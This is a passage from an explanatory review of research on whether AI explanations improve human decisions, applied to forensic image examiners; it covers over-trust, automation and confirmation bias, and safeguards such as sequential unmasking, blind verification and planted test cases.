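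Average accuracy can stay the same even when both rows of the table change. Suppose an examiner judges 50 files with a system that is right on 42 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 39 of the 42 right answers and rejects 6 of the 8 wrong ones, so she is correct on 45 files, or 90%. With explanations, she accepts 41 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones. Her accuracy is still 90%, but she now accepts four wrong answers instead of two. If those are false findings of manipulation, a court would probably consider the explanations harmful, but a study that reported only accuracy would show no effect.

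### What the pooled studies found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest review, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. AI advice therefore usually helped, but complementary performance was not the norm.

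Much depended on who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from the same research group, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
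| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

They found no significant difference between systems that explained their answers and systems that did not. However, the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, which could have hidden a small benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolates the effect better by comparing people who received AI advice with an explanation to people who received AI advice without one. Across 27 articles, with about 7,700 participants in this comparison, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, that would be an improvement of about half a percentage point.

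Even this figure may be too high. In studies with a high risk of bias, meaning serious weaknesses in design or reporting, the gain was 0.28, compared with 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Displays of the inputs that drove an answer, the nearest equivalent to a chart of module contributions, added 0.11. The analysis pooled only accuracy, so it cannot show whether people also accepted more wrong answers.

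Feedback may explain some of the disappointing results. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 papers included such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30, although the data were also compatible with a small loss. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

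Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. This is plausible but unproven, because none of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback. If it is true, explanations are unlikely to help in ordinary casework unless laboratories supply the feedback through practice files.

Pooling separate judgments is a more dependable way to achieve complementary performance. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat either alone, because the two made different mistakes. The finding agrees with the deepfake results of Postiglione and colleagues. Pooling also doesn't require anyone to understand an explanation.

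### When explanations make people agree more

Several studies before 2020 reported that explanations improved people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it would have raised their scores. Letting the AI decide alone would have raised accuracy further.

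Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their experiments, 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. They received feedback after each review and could earn a bonus for beating the AI's score, which they could not do by copying its answers.

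On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, which is complementary performance. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On the other two tasks, explanations also did not improve accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

The averages concealed two opposite effects on the beer reviews and the law school questions. An explanation of the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Replacing the software's highlights with better ones chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews. The participants who judged reviews also had feedback, so feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it is evidently not sufficient.

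The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged them, highlighting its reasons raised accuracy by 5%. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was relatively unsure. Participants then agreed with the unsure answers less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One reason may be that 18 of the 25 review answers in the unsure half were right, so a general increase in doubt could easily lead participants to reject more right answers than wrong ones. A warning that a forensic system's modules disagree has the same weakness unless it helps the examiner identify which module is wrong.

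### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. Fok and Weld's argument about verification leads to a similar prediction, which is easy to test with mazes.

In five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Following a path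 through a maze that large is much quicker than solving it.

The same path written out as directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than no explanation. Participants had to trace the directions through the maze step by step.

A small exploratory study made the errors as obvious as possible by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People evidently use an explanation that shows them a clear mistake. But software that can detect its own mistake could usually correct the answer instead of explaining it. A forensic program does not normally detect that the phone's processing caused a noise anomaly, and if it did, it could discount the finding. It could still flag warning signs, such as a photograph that is darker than any image used to calibrate the noise module.

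People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Examiners have much more at stake, which should make them more willing to check, although a heavy caseload could make them less willing.

### Professionals who received misleading advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

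Each participant then saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. A random half of the group also saw image-based explanations. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were about 2 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations could still have given some protection. Even with explanations, however, clinicians were less accurate than they were without any AI.

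According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians mostly failed to benefit from this information. This is a serious challenge to the case for module-level explanations, which assumes that an examiner with comparable information will discard a conclusion that came from an irrelevant source, such as a face-swap detector applied to a landscape.

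A module's name may be easier to act on than a heat map. From a highlighted patch of bone, a reader can't tell that the model is measuring bone density, or why that is a mistake. A label such as "Main support: face-swap detector" is much more explicit. But a label helps only with the errors it can reveal, and we can't assume from the experiment that professionals will notice even those.

More recent research on professionals has not found a large benefit from heat maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies as having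 a low risk of bias.

Some studies with positive results could not have detected over-trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct. An explanation that only made people more willing to follow the advice would have produced the same result.

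*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports a more promising result from two experiments in which domain experts made a series of predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Some experts first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions. They became better at judging their own ability, handed over more predictions, and made better choices about which ones to hand over. The effect appeared mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own.

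An examiner cannot let software decide her conclusion, but she must decide which findings to check herself. She might make that decision better if she learned beforehand how each module works and where it tends to outperform her. This explanation would differ in kind from a chart of contributions for one photograph, and a laboratory could provide it during training.

### Who asks for more information?

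An explanation also has no effect on someone who never looks at it. In further experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) let volunteers recruited online choose whether to see more information. The AI was again right on about 93% of the face pairs. The extra information was only a similarity score, so these experiments did not test explanations that give reasons.

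In an experiment with 77 people, participants saw the AI's verdict on every pair and could press a key to see the score. They asked for the score on only 13% of the pairs. They asked more often when the verdict was wrong (20%) than when it was right (12%), and were less likely to follow the verdict after asking. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked when they were already sceptical. Examiners might likewise open an optional chart of module contributions only when they already had doubts, so those most at risk of over-trust would not see it.

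In another experiment, 86 people first judged each pair alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and 41% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Their average accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5% but not significantly different from their accuracy when they saw the verdict from the start.

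This arrangement gives no warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake, which happened in 1.9% of decisions. As a result, participants' final answers matched wrong AI verdicts slightly more often than when they always saw the verdict (2.8% versus 2.1%). Forensic software that showed the modules' outputs only when they conflicted would also give no warning when two modules reacted to the same harmless processing.

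### Which of these conditions hold for module-level explanations?

The maze studies give the best reason for optimism, because the explanation helped when it made checking much easier than doing the task. A module-level explanation does this only partly, since the examiner still has to do the check, and the effort required varies enormously. She can look for a reported metadata anomaly in a hex editor within minutes, but taking test pictures with the same phone could take a day. The explanation is therefore most likely to reduce over-trust when it leads to a quick and fairly conclusive check and the alternative is a long search through the whole file.

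A chart of contributions can reveal an inapplicable module or, if it groups overlapping modules, double counting, but it cannot reveal that a module's finding is false. For false findings, the chart resembles the highlighted words in the review experiments, which made the AI's answer more convincing without showing whether it was right.

The relative accuracy of the system and the examiner also matters, and it changes with the material. In other fields, people tended to gain from AI advice when they were more accurate than the AI. The investigator in the study by Rettinger and colleagues was in this position, being far more accurate than the free AI classifiers. If a system interprets files better than the examiner does, she would probably need outside evidence to improve on it. A laboratory needs to measure both on its own kinds of files to know which is more accurate.

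Expertise did not reliably protect people from bad advice, as the clinicians' 11-point loss shows. Its main advantage may be knowing what to test next, which these experiments did not measure. An examiner knows that portrait mode can disturb sensor noise, and she can request the phone and test it. The clinicians had only fixed case descriptions and the people reading reviews had only the text, so neither group could obtain more evidence. Even the null results therefore leave open whether explanations help experts choose their next examination. To find out, researchers would have to let participants order further tests and record whether the explanation led them to the one that exposed the error.

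## Why do experts over-trust explanations, and what reduces it?

Experts over-trust explanations for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. An examiner may accept a wrong conclusion because she read it before looking at the photograph, in which case she needs to see the photograph first, or because two overlapping modules looked like independent support, in which case the display needs to make the overlap clear. Forensic laboratories have the most experience with procedures that withhold a suggested answer until the examiner has recorded her own. Nobody appears to have tested any safeguard on forensic examiners using module-level explanations, so the evidence for each comes from related work, much of it on fingerprint comparison.

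### Automation bias and the order of fingerprint candidates

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The best forensic evidence for it comes from the Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), software that searches a database for prints resembling one from a crime scene and returns a ranked list of candidates. The examiner compares the candidates with the crime-scene print and decides whether any match.

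Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the ranking influences examiners' decisions. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists, with an average of 15 candidates each, as part of their normal casework. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers put in one of four positions, from first to last. If examiners judged every pair only on its ridges, they would do equally well wherever the match appeared.

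The matching print's position in the list affected how often the examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on it. When they identified the wrong print, it was more likely to come from the top of the list, even if the correct one appeared further down. The similarity scores of the matching prints had no effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), which summarises a 2012 journal article by Dror and colleagues, adds that examiners spent longer on whichever print came first.

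This is unusually strong evidence, because the participants were working examiners doing ordinary work and the researchers knew the right answers. It also shows how a sensible habit can cause errors. Gibb and Riemen (2023) point out in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that if 95% of an accurate system's hits are at the top of the list, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. An examiner who looked only at the top candidate would miss one in twenty of those hits and would probably never find out.

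A chart of module contributions sorted by size is also a ranked list. If examiners treat it as they treated the fingerprint lists, they will concentrate on the longest bar and only glance at the others, even though checking a smaller contribution can be more likely to change the decision.

The evidence on scores is less consistent. Gibb and Riemen believe that scores can sway fingerprint examiners, but Dror and Wertheim did not find this effect. In the 2025 face-recognition experiment, 149 lay people compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence" scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as more similar to the criminal (4.21) than the one with the lowest (3.20). But they were about equally likely to pick each of the three as the criminal.

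### Confirmation bias, when an explanation fits the case theory

In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint on a bag of detonators from the Madrid train bombings. The American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Latent Fingerprint Report* (2017) recounts how three FBI examiners and an expert Mayfield had hired all attributed the print to him. He spent two weeks in custody before investigators found a better match. According to the official inquiry, the examiners had found as many as ten points of unusual similarity and then, influenced by Mayfield's own prints, began to see further features in the crime-scene print that were not there.

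An explanation could do the same to an image examiner. Suppose a detective believes that someone pasted a knife into the lower left of a photograph, and the software reports a noise anomaly in that region. The examiner now has two reasons to expect an edit there, and an ordinary compression artifact along the blade may look like the edge of a pasted object. The examiner becomes less likely to test the explanation the more closely it fits the detective's theory.

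Case information can influence experts even without software. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) cites a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the article's own experiment, participants also compared a second criminal with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned biography. Of those who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with a record of similar crimes and 22.6% chose the man with a military record. The article suggests that a story may bias people more than a number does, but the design can't establish this because the faces in the biography task were all Black and those in the score task were all White, while most participants were White. Most participants also failed an attention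 check.

### Journalists in simulated breaking news

A study found both biases in journalists using DeFake, a deepfake detector that researchers built for newsrooms and that works much like the systems discussed here. It analyses single video frames, changes between frames, signs of audio manipulation and the speaker's identity. To see how journalists would use it, its developers designed *Dungeons and Deepfakes*, a role-playing exercise modelled on Dungeons & Dragons. A researcher presents a breaking story that depends on a video, and the journalist chooses how to verify it and whether to publish. South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes* describes an early session in which a researcher ran a reporter through the game over Zoom, using a story that would have been major news if true.

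The 24 journalists in the US study generally began with traditional methods, such as calling established sources, and turned to DeFake when they ran into obstacles, including lack of time. They verified videos more thoroughly when the story had high social or political impact. A few relied too much on the tool, "especially when results matched their initial impressions", according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*.

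The team also ran the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh. In both countries, time pressure, the impact of the story and any explicit suspicion that a video was fake affected how people used the tool. The researchers also observed automation bias and confirmation bias.

When the tool agreed with their first impression, some journalists apparently saw no need to look further. This is a problem for any display of supporting and contradicting modules, because an examiner who already suspects an edit can always find a bar that supports the suspicion. The study doesn't show how common the problem is, since it reports only "a few" of 24 participants. The participants also knew that no real story was at stake, and the researchers were studying their own tool. The researchers still urged caution about releasing such detectors until journalists understand their limits, and said developers should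 disclose what makes a tool less accurate, such as poor lighting or heavy compression.

### Reasons mistaken for competence

Detailed reasons from a human expert are usually a good sign, because giving them takes knowledge and effort, and an opposing expert may expose any that are false. People may trust detailed reasons from software in the same way, even though software can produce them very easily, including reasons that had nothing to do with its conclusion.

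Suppose an examiner receives a score of 0.87 for a photograph, along with the explanation that "a discontinuity in sensor noise at lower left is consistent with local replacement". The explanation gives her something to check, but until she has checked it, she has hardly more reason to believe the conclusion than if she had seen only the score. In the deception experiment described earlier, even words highlighted at random changed people's decisions, so an explanation can influence decisions without containing any information.

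Technical detail can make the problem worse. In the face-recognition experiment, the mock software displayed each random score beside a list of the facial features it had supposedly compared. The researchers did not test whether the list made the scores more believable, but real products often present results similarly.

### Dependent modules mistaken for independent witnesses

Agreement between two modules is weaker evidence when both rely on the same information, just as two witnesses who read about a crime in the same newspaper do not corroborate each other. In the worked example, the noise and compression modules rely largely on the same information, and counting them as independent raised the calculated probability of manipulation from 17% to 62%.

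People can create the same kind of dependence. If an examiner crops a region because it looks suspicious, saves the crop and runs three modules on it, all three may react to the extra save. If she then tells a colleague the results, the colleague's agreement may look like a fourth source of support. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* cites work by Dror, a psychologist who studies forensic decisions, on how small biases early in an investigation can "cascade" and "snowball" in this way.

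Case information can also be counted twice. For example, the findings in a file might have a likelihood ratio of 4, but an examiner who has heard about the suspect's confession might read them more strongly and report 20. If the confession has a ratio of 10 and is independent of the findings, the correct total is 40. A court that multiplied her 20 by 10 would get 200, and nothing in her report would show that the confession had already raised her figure.

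### Looking only where the explanation points

The Next Web (2019) reports a rape-homicide case in which detectives told a laboratory to test only for semen. The examiners followed this instruction, which was too narrow, and missed blood that turned out to be integral to the case.

A module-level explanation is always too narrow, because it can only cover the modules that the software has. No module for noise, compression or metadata will reveal that an unedited photograph shows a different street or was taken two years before the event in the caption. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes how newsrooms supplement a detector's score by tracing the first post and the accounts that spread it, looking for signs of coordination, and comparing the material with independent sources. An image examiner could similarly compare shadows with the claimed time of day, or a shop sign with other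 pictures of the street. She should list such checks before opening the explanation, because otherwise she might limit her examination to what it covers.

The blood case is also an argument against hiding information from examiners. The researchers who cited it concluded that not knowing the context may do more harm than being biased by it, and psychological studies have found that a biased process can still lead to an accurate decision. The 2025 face-recognition article rejects this argument. An examiner who reaches the right answer because of irrelevant information has contributed no expertise, but a court will assume that she has.

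The two positions conflict less if information relevant to the task is separated from information that isn't. Gibb and Riemen treat the surface a fingerprint was on and the method used to make it visible as relevant, but not the suspect's criminal history or alibi. Someone examining a photograph needs to know that it went through a messaging app, because that changes what the compression finding means, but doesn't need to know that the suspect confessed. Some laboratories have a case manager who knows the background and passes on only what the analyst needs. AAAS recommends this but notes that a case manager may not recognise why a piece of information matters.

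### Dismissing a correct output

An examiner can also reject a correct conclusion. She may dismiss a high score from the AI classifier because the picture looks natural to her, although the newest generators leave few visible traces. Or she may disregard the noise module on bright images because she has seen it fail on dark ones. In one of the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, people often kept wrong answers that the AI had correctly contradicted.

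Wrongly rejecting a true match may be the more common error in fingerprint work. Gibb and Riemen cite a large study in which examiners wrongly identified 0.1% of non-matching pairs but wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching ones. When the pair comes from a database search, a wrong exclusion means that the software found the right person and the examiner rejected the match. Gibb and Riemen mention ordinary causes such as fatigue at the end of the day, a question from a colleague, and a print that appears at an unexpected angle.

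Some of the resistance to algorithms in forensic science comes from those who want to preserve traditional practice and autonomous decisions (Swofford and Champod, 2021). Two thirds of fingerprint examiners in one survey considered it inappropriate to report results as probabilities, according to *Shining a Light on Black Box Studies* (2022) from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. Their most common worry was that defence lawyers would exploit the uncertainty or that others would misunderstand it. A safeguard that only makes such examiners more suspicious of software could therefore increase their errors.

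### Why a warning is not enough

AAAS explains why the easiest safeguard, telling examiners about these biases and asking them to be careful, is unlikely to work. It uses four conditions from the psychologists Wilson and Brekke. To correct for an unwanted influence, a person has to notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her judgment to correct it. An examiner who has read "0.87, mainly noise" may well want to be fair, but she can't know how much reading it changed what she then saw in the lower left of the picture.

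Other safeguards change the procedure or the display instead. They differ greatly in how much evidence comes from forensic examiners.

| Safeguard | Experience with forensic examiners | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgment first | Routine use in some fingerprint laboratories | An unguided first examination |
| Prompts that force reflection | None found | Extra time, and users dislike them |
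| Contradicting modules first | None found | May discredit right conclusions |
| Flagging shared inputs | None found | The laboratory has to measure overlap |
| Planted test errors | Blind test cases in several disciplines | Realistic cases are hard to make |
| Second examiner without the explanation | Casework comparison and routine use | Roughly doubles the labour |

### Recording a judgment before seeing the output

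Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that controls the order in which an examiner receives information. She examines the evidence itself first and records what she finds before seeing anything that might suggest an answer. An expanded version also ranks the remaining information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first. *Biased and Biasing* stresses that even relevant information can bias. For instance, an examiner needs the suspect's fingerprint to make the comparison, but it can lead her to see features that the crime-scene print lacks.

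The FBI adopted such a sequence for fingerprints after the Mayfield error. In the Dutch police system that Gibb and Riemen describe, examiners likewise see the reference print only after analysing the crime-scene mark. The police were also considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, but wanted more research first.

For the photograph, the sequence might be:

1. Examine the picture and the file without the software's results, and record an opinion and how sure it is.
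2. See which regions and properties the modules flagged, without the score or the direction of each contribution.
3. Examine those places and record what is there.
4. See the full explanation, and record any change of opinion and the reason for it.

The second step is the compromise mentioned earlier, in which the software shows the expert which regions to check but not the conclusion. A list of flagged regions still suggests that something is wrong in them, so the software could add a few regions that no module flagged. If she reports anomalies in those just as often, her findings in the flagged regions mean little.

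People who see the output only after recording their own judgment may still change their minds for bad reasons, according to the 2025 face-recognition article, but the record at least shows the change. The evidence that judging first improves accuracy is also thin, since it made no significant difference in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues. Writing down a first opinion may even make an examiner reluctant to abandon a mistake.

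### Prompts that force reflection

An interface can be designed to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to request it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

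The result doesn't always hold in other settings. In the eyewitness experiment by Kelso and colleagues, a cognitive forcing design reduced bias less than the AI's plain estimate did. However, the AI's estimates always pointed in the right direction, so anything that made people hesitate to follow them would have looked harmful.

A useful forensic prompt would concern a specific finding. An examiner can click through "Are you sure?" without thinking, but "What would this region look like if the phone had blurred the background?" requires her to think of a rival cause, and her answer may lead directly to a check. An examiner who sees the same question on every file will soon have a standard answer, so software should probably ask it only about findings that could reverse the decision.

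### Showing contradicting modules first

If people pay most attention to the top of a list, software could list the evidence against its conclusion first. For the photograph, the examiner would read about the clean metadata before the noise and compression findings.

This is easy to build but could mislead in the other direction. Metadata are easy to forge, so the finding at the top would be one of the least reliable. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people shown evidence for the opposite answer agreed with the AI less often but were no more accurate.

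Shuffling the modules, as some fingerprint examiners propose for candidate lists, avoids consistently favouring one side. Order would still affect each case, because one module must come first. Showing the two sides next to each other seems better for an examiner who has time to read both, though only an experiment could show whether she does.

### Flagging shared inputs

Software can mark modules that are not independent. Developers already know about some of the overlaps, such as two classifiers trained on the same images or two modules that process the same resized copy. Laboratories can find others only by running the modules on known cases and counting how often they react together.

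The flag should include the joint likelihood ratio for noise and compression, which is 25, because this prevents two mistakes. An examiner who reads only that "noise and compression may share a cause" might ignore the flag and keep the inflated overall ratio of 160, or she might distrust both findings and drop them, which leaves a ratio of 0.8. The correct overall ratio is 20.

Such a flag might help users like the investigator in Rettinger and colleagues' study, who mistook overlapping marks on a genuine photograph for manipulation. Researchers could easily test this by showing participants the same files with and without the grouping.

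### Planted test errors

Planted cases with known answers can supply the feedback that casework rarely gives. They work best if nobody recognises them. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that examiners know when they are taking an ordinary proficiency test, which may inflate their accuracy.

The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises its test cases as real work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme, which covers six sections, including firearms, fingerprints and digital and audio-video evidence. In the fingerprint section, staff planted 376 prints in 144 cases over two years. CSAFE reports that print quality was significantly associated with examiners' conclusions and accuracy. The test also covered the search software, which listed the correct source among its top ten results only 41.7%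 of the time, compared with the 53.4% researchers had expected from the prints' quality.

Houston's programme measures the performance of the whole laboratory and was not designed to test over-trust. To test over-trust, a laboratory should plant files that its software misinterprets, so that examiners see the software's real explanation for a wrong conclusion. It would need many such files, because an examiner who catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

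Blind proficiency tests are hard to run. A police force has to submit a fake case, the laboratory has to stop the result from being released as a real one, and making realistic material takes skill. A 2014 survey found that only 10% of US forensic laboratories used them. CSAFE suggests that laboratories share materials and costs, and that senior managers openly support the tests, which challenge "the cultural myth of 100% accuracy".

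A related method places known-innocent samples, called fillers, beside the suspect's sample. An examiner who matches the evidence to a filler has made an error. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* reports that fillers substantially reduced false matches to innocent suspects among mock fingerprint examiners, but that neither this method nor the standard one was better overall. For images, the fillers could be authentic pictures from the same phone. If the examiner sees the same signs of editing in those, the signs are poor evidence that the questioned picture was edited.

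### A second examiner who has not seen the explanation

In blind verification, a second examiner works on the case without knowing the first one's conclusion. If the system produces explanations, she should not see those either, because a chart with "noise, lower left" at the top reveals both the expected answer and where to look for it. Casual remarks can also give away the expected answer. Gibb and Riemen give the example of a colleague who hands over a print and says it is an easy identification.

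Their account of the Dutch police workflow shows what strict separation involves. After a hit, two further examiners each analyse and compare the print alone. If they disagree, three more can do the same and then discuss their findings under a temporary chair. If those three still disagree, the most conservative opinion prevails. A difficult print can require eight examiners in all. The police often skip the last stage because other prints already identify the same person.

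The European casework study described earlier is good evidence that this separation changes conclusions, but not that it makes them more accurate. Examiners may also disagree because they apply different standards. At the Houston laboratory in 2018, one examiner reported a possible match in 13.3% of database searches and another in 27.1%. Two examiners should therefore compare their reasons after both have recorded a conclusion.

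Two examiners who rely on their eyes may miss the same well-made fake, even if they never speak to each other, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. If a laboratory can do only a few blind verifications, it should probably use them on cases where the first examiner changed her mind after seeing the software's output.

### What to record

An opposing expert can assess how an explanation influenced the examiner only if the laboratory has kept the explanation. Software updates can change how a system divides credit between modules, so the record should contain the explanation exactly as it appeared, with the software version. It should also include the checks that the examiner skipped, because a list of completed checks might look thorough even if she had tested only the contradicting modules.

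For the photograph, with an invented outcome, the record might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opinion before the output | No clear sign of editing; moderately sure |
| Explanation displayed | Likelihood ratio 20; noise and compression +1.40 together, AI classifier +0.60, metadata −0.70 |
| Check made | Test pictures from the same phone in portrait mode show the same noise and compression findings |
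| Check skipped | AI classifier on similar pictures, because discrediting it would only lower the ratio further |
| Opinion afterwards | Likelihood ratio 0.8; the findings do not support manipulation |

Gibb and Riemen recommend software that stores every step, so that others can audit the work and the examiner can explain it in court. They also describe a "blame culture" in forensic science, in which examiners have lost their certification or their jobs over errors. Examiners will be less honest in detailed records if they expect punishment for what they reveal. Aviation investigators, by contrast, publish their findings to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame.

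### Rules in the European Union and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use it to evaluate the reliability of evidence when investigating or prosecuting crimes. A program that police use to judge whether a photograph is genuine would normally count as high-risk, although the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The category does not cover programs that journalists or defence experts use.

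Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Other provisions require automatic logs and oversight by people with suitable training and authority.

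These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that postponed them for this group of high-risk systems, came into force on 27 July 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists law enforcement among the affected uses. Laboratories can use the time to choose procedures. If AAAS is right that people cannot correct for a bias merely by knowing about it, training on automation bias will do little unless the laboratory also changes what examiners see and when.

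Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Its current text, set out in SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations*, requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, is based on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. An examiner who relied on a combined conclusion should therefore expect questions about the software's error rate and her own checks. SWGDE adds that even the most advanced computer-aided analysis requires some observation by the examiner.

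A proposed Rule 707 would apply to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The court could admit the output only if it met the reliability standards for expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the normal timetable for amendments it could not take effect before 1 December 2027. It would not apply to an examiner who testifies about her own conclusion, because Rule 702 already covers that testimony. It would apply if a prosecutor tried to present the software's score and explanation to a jury with no expert to question.
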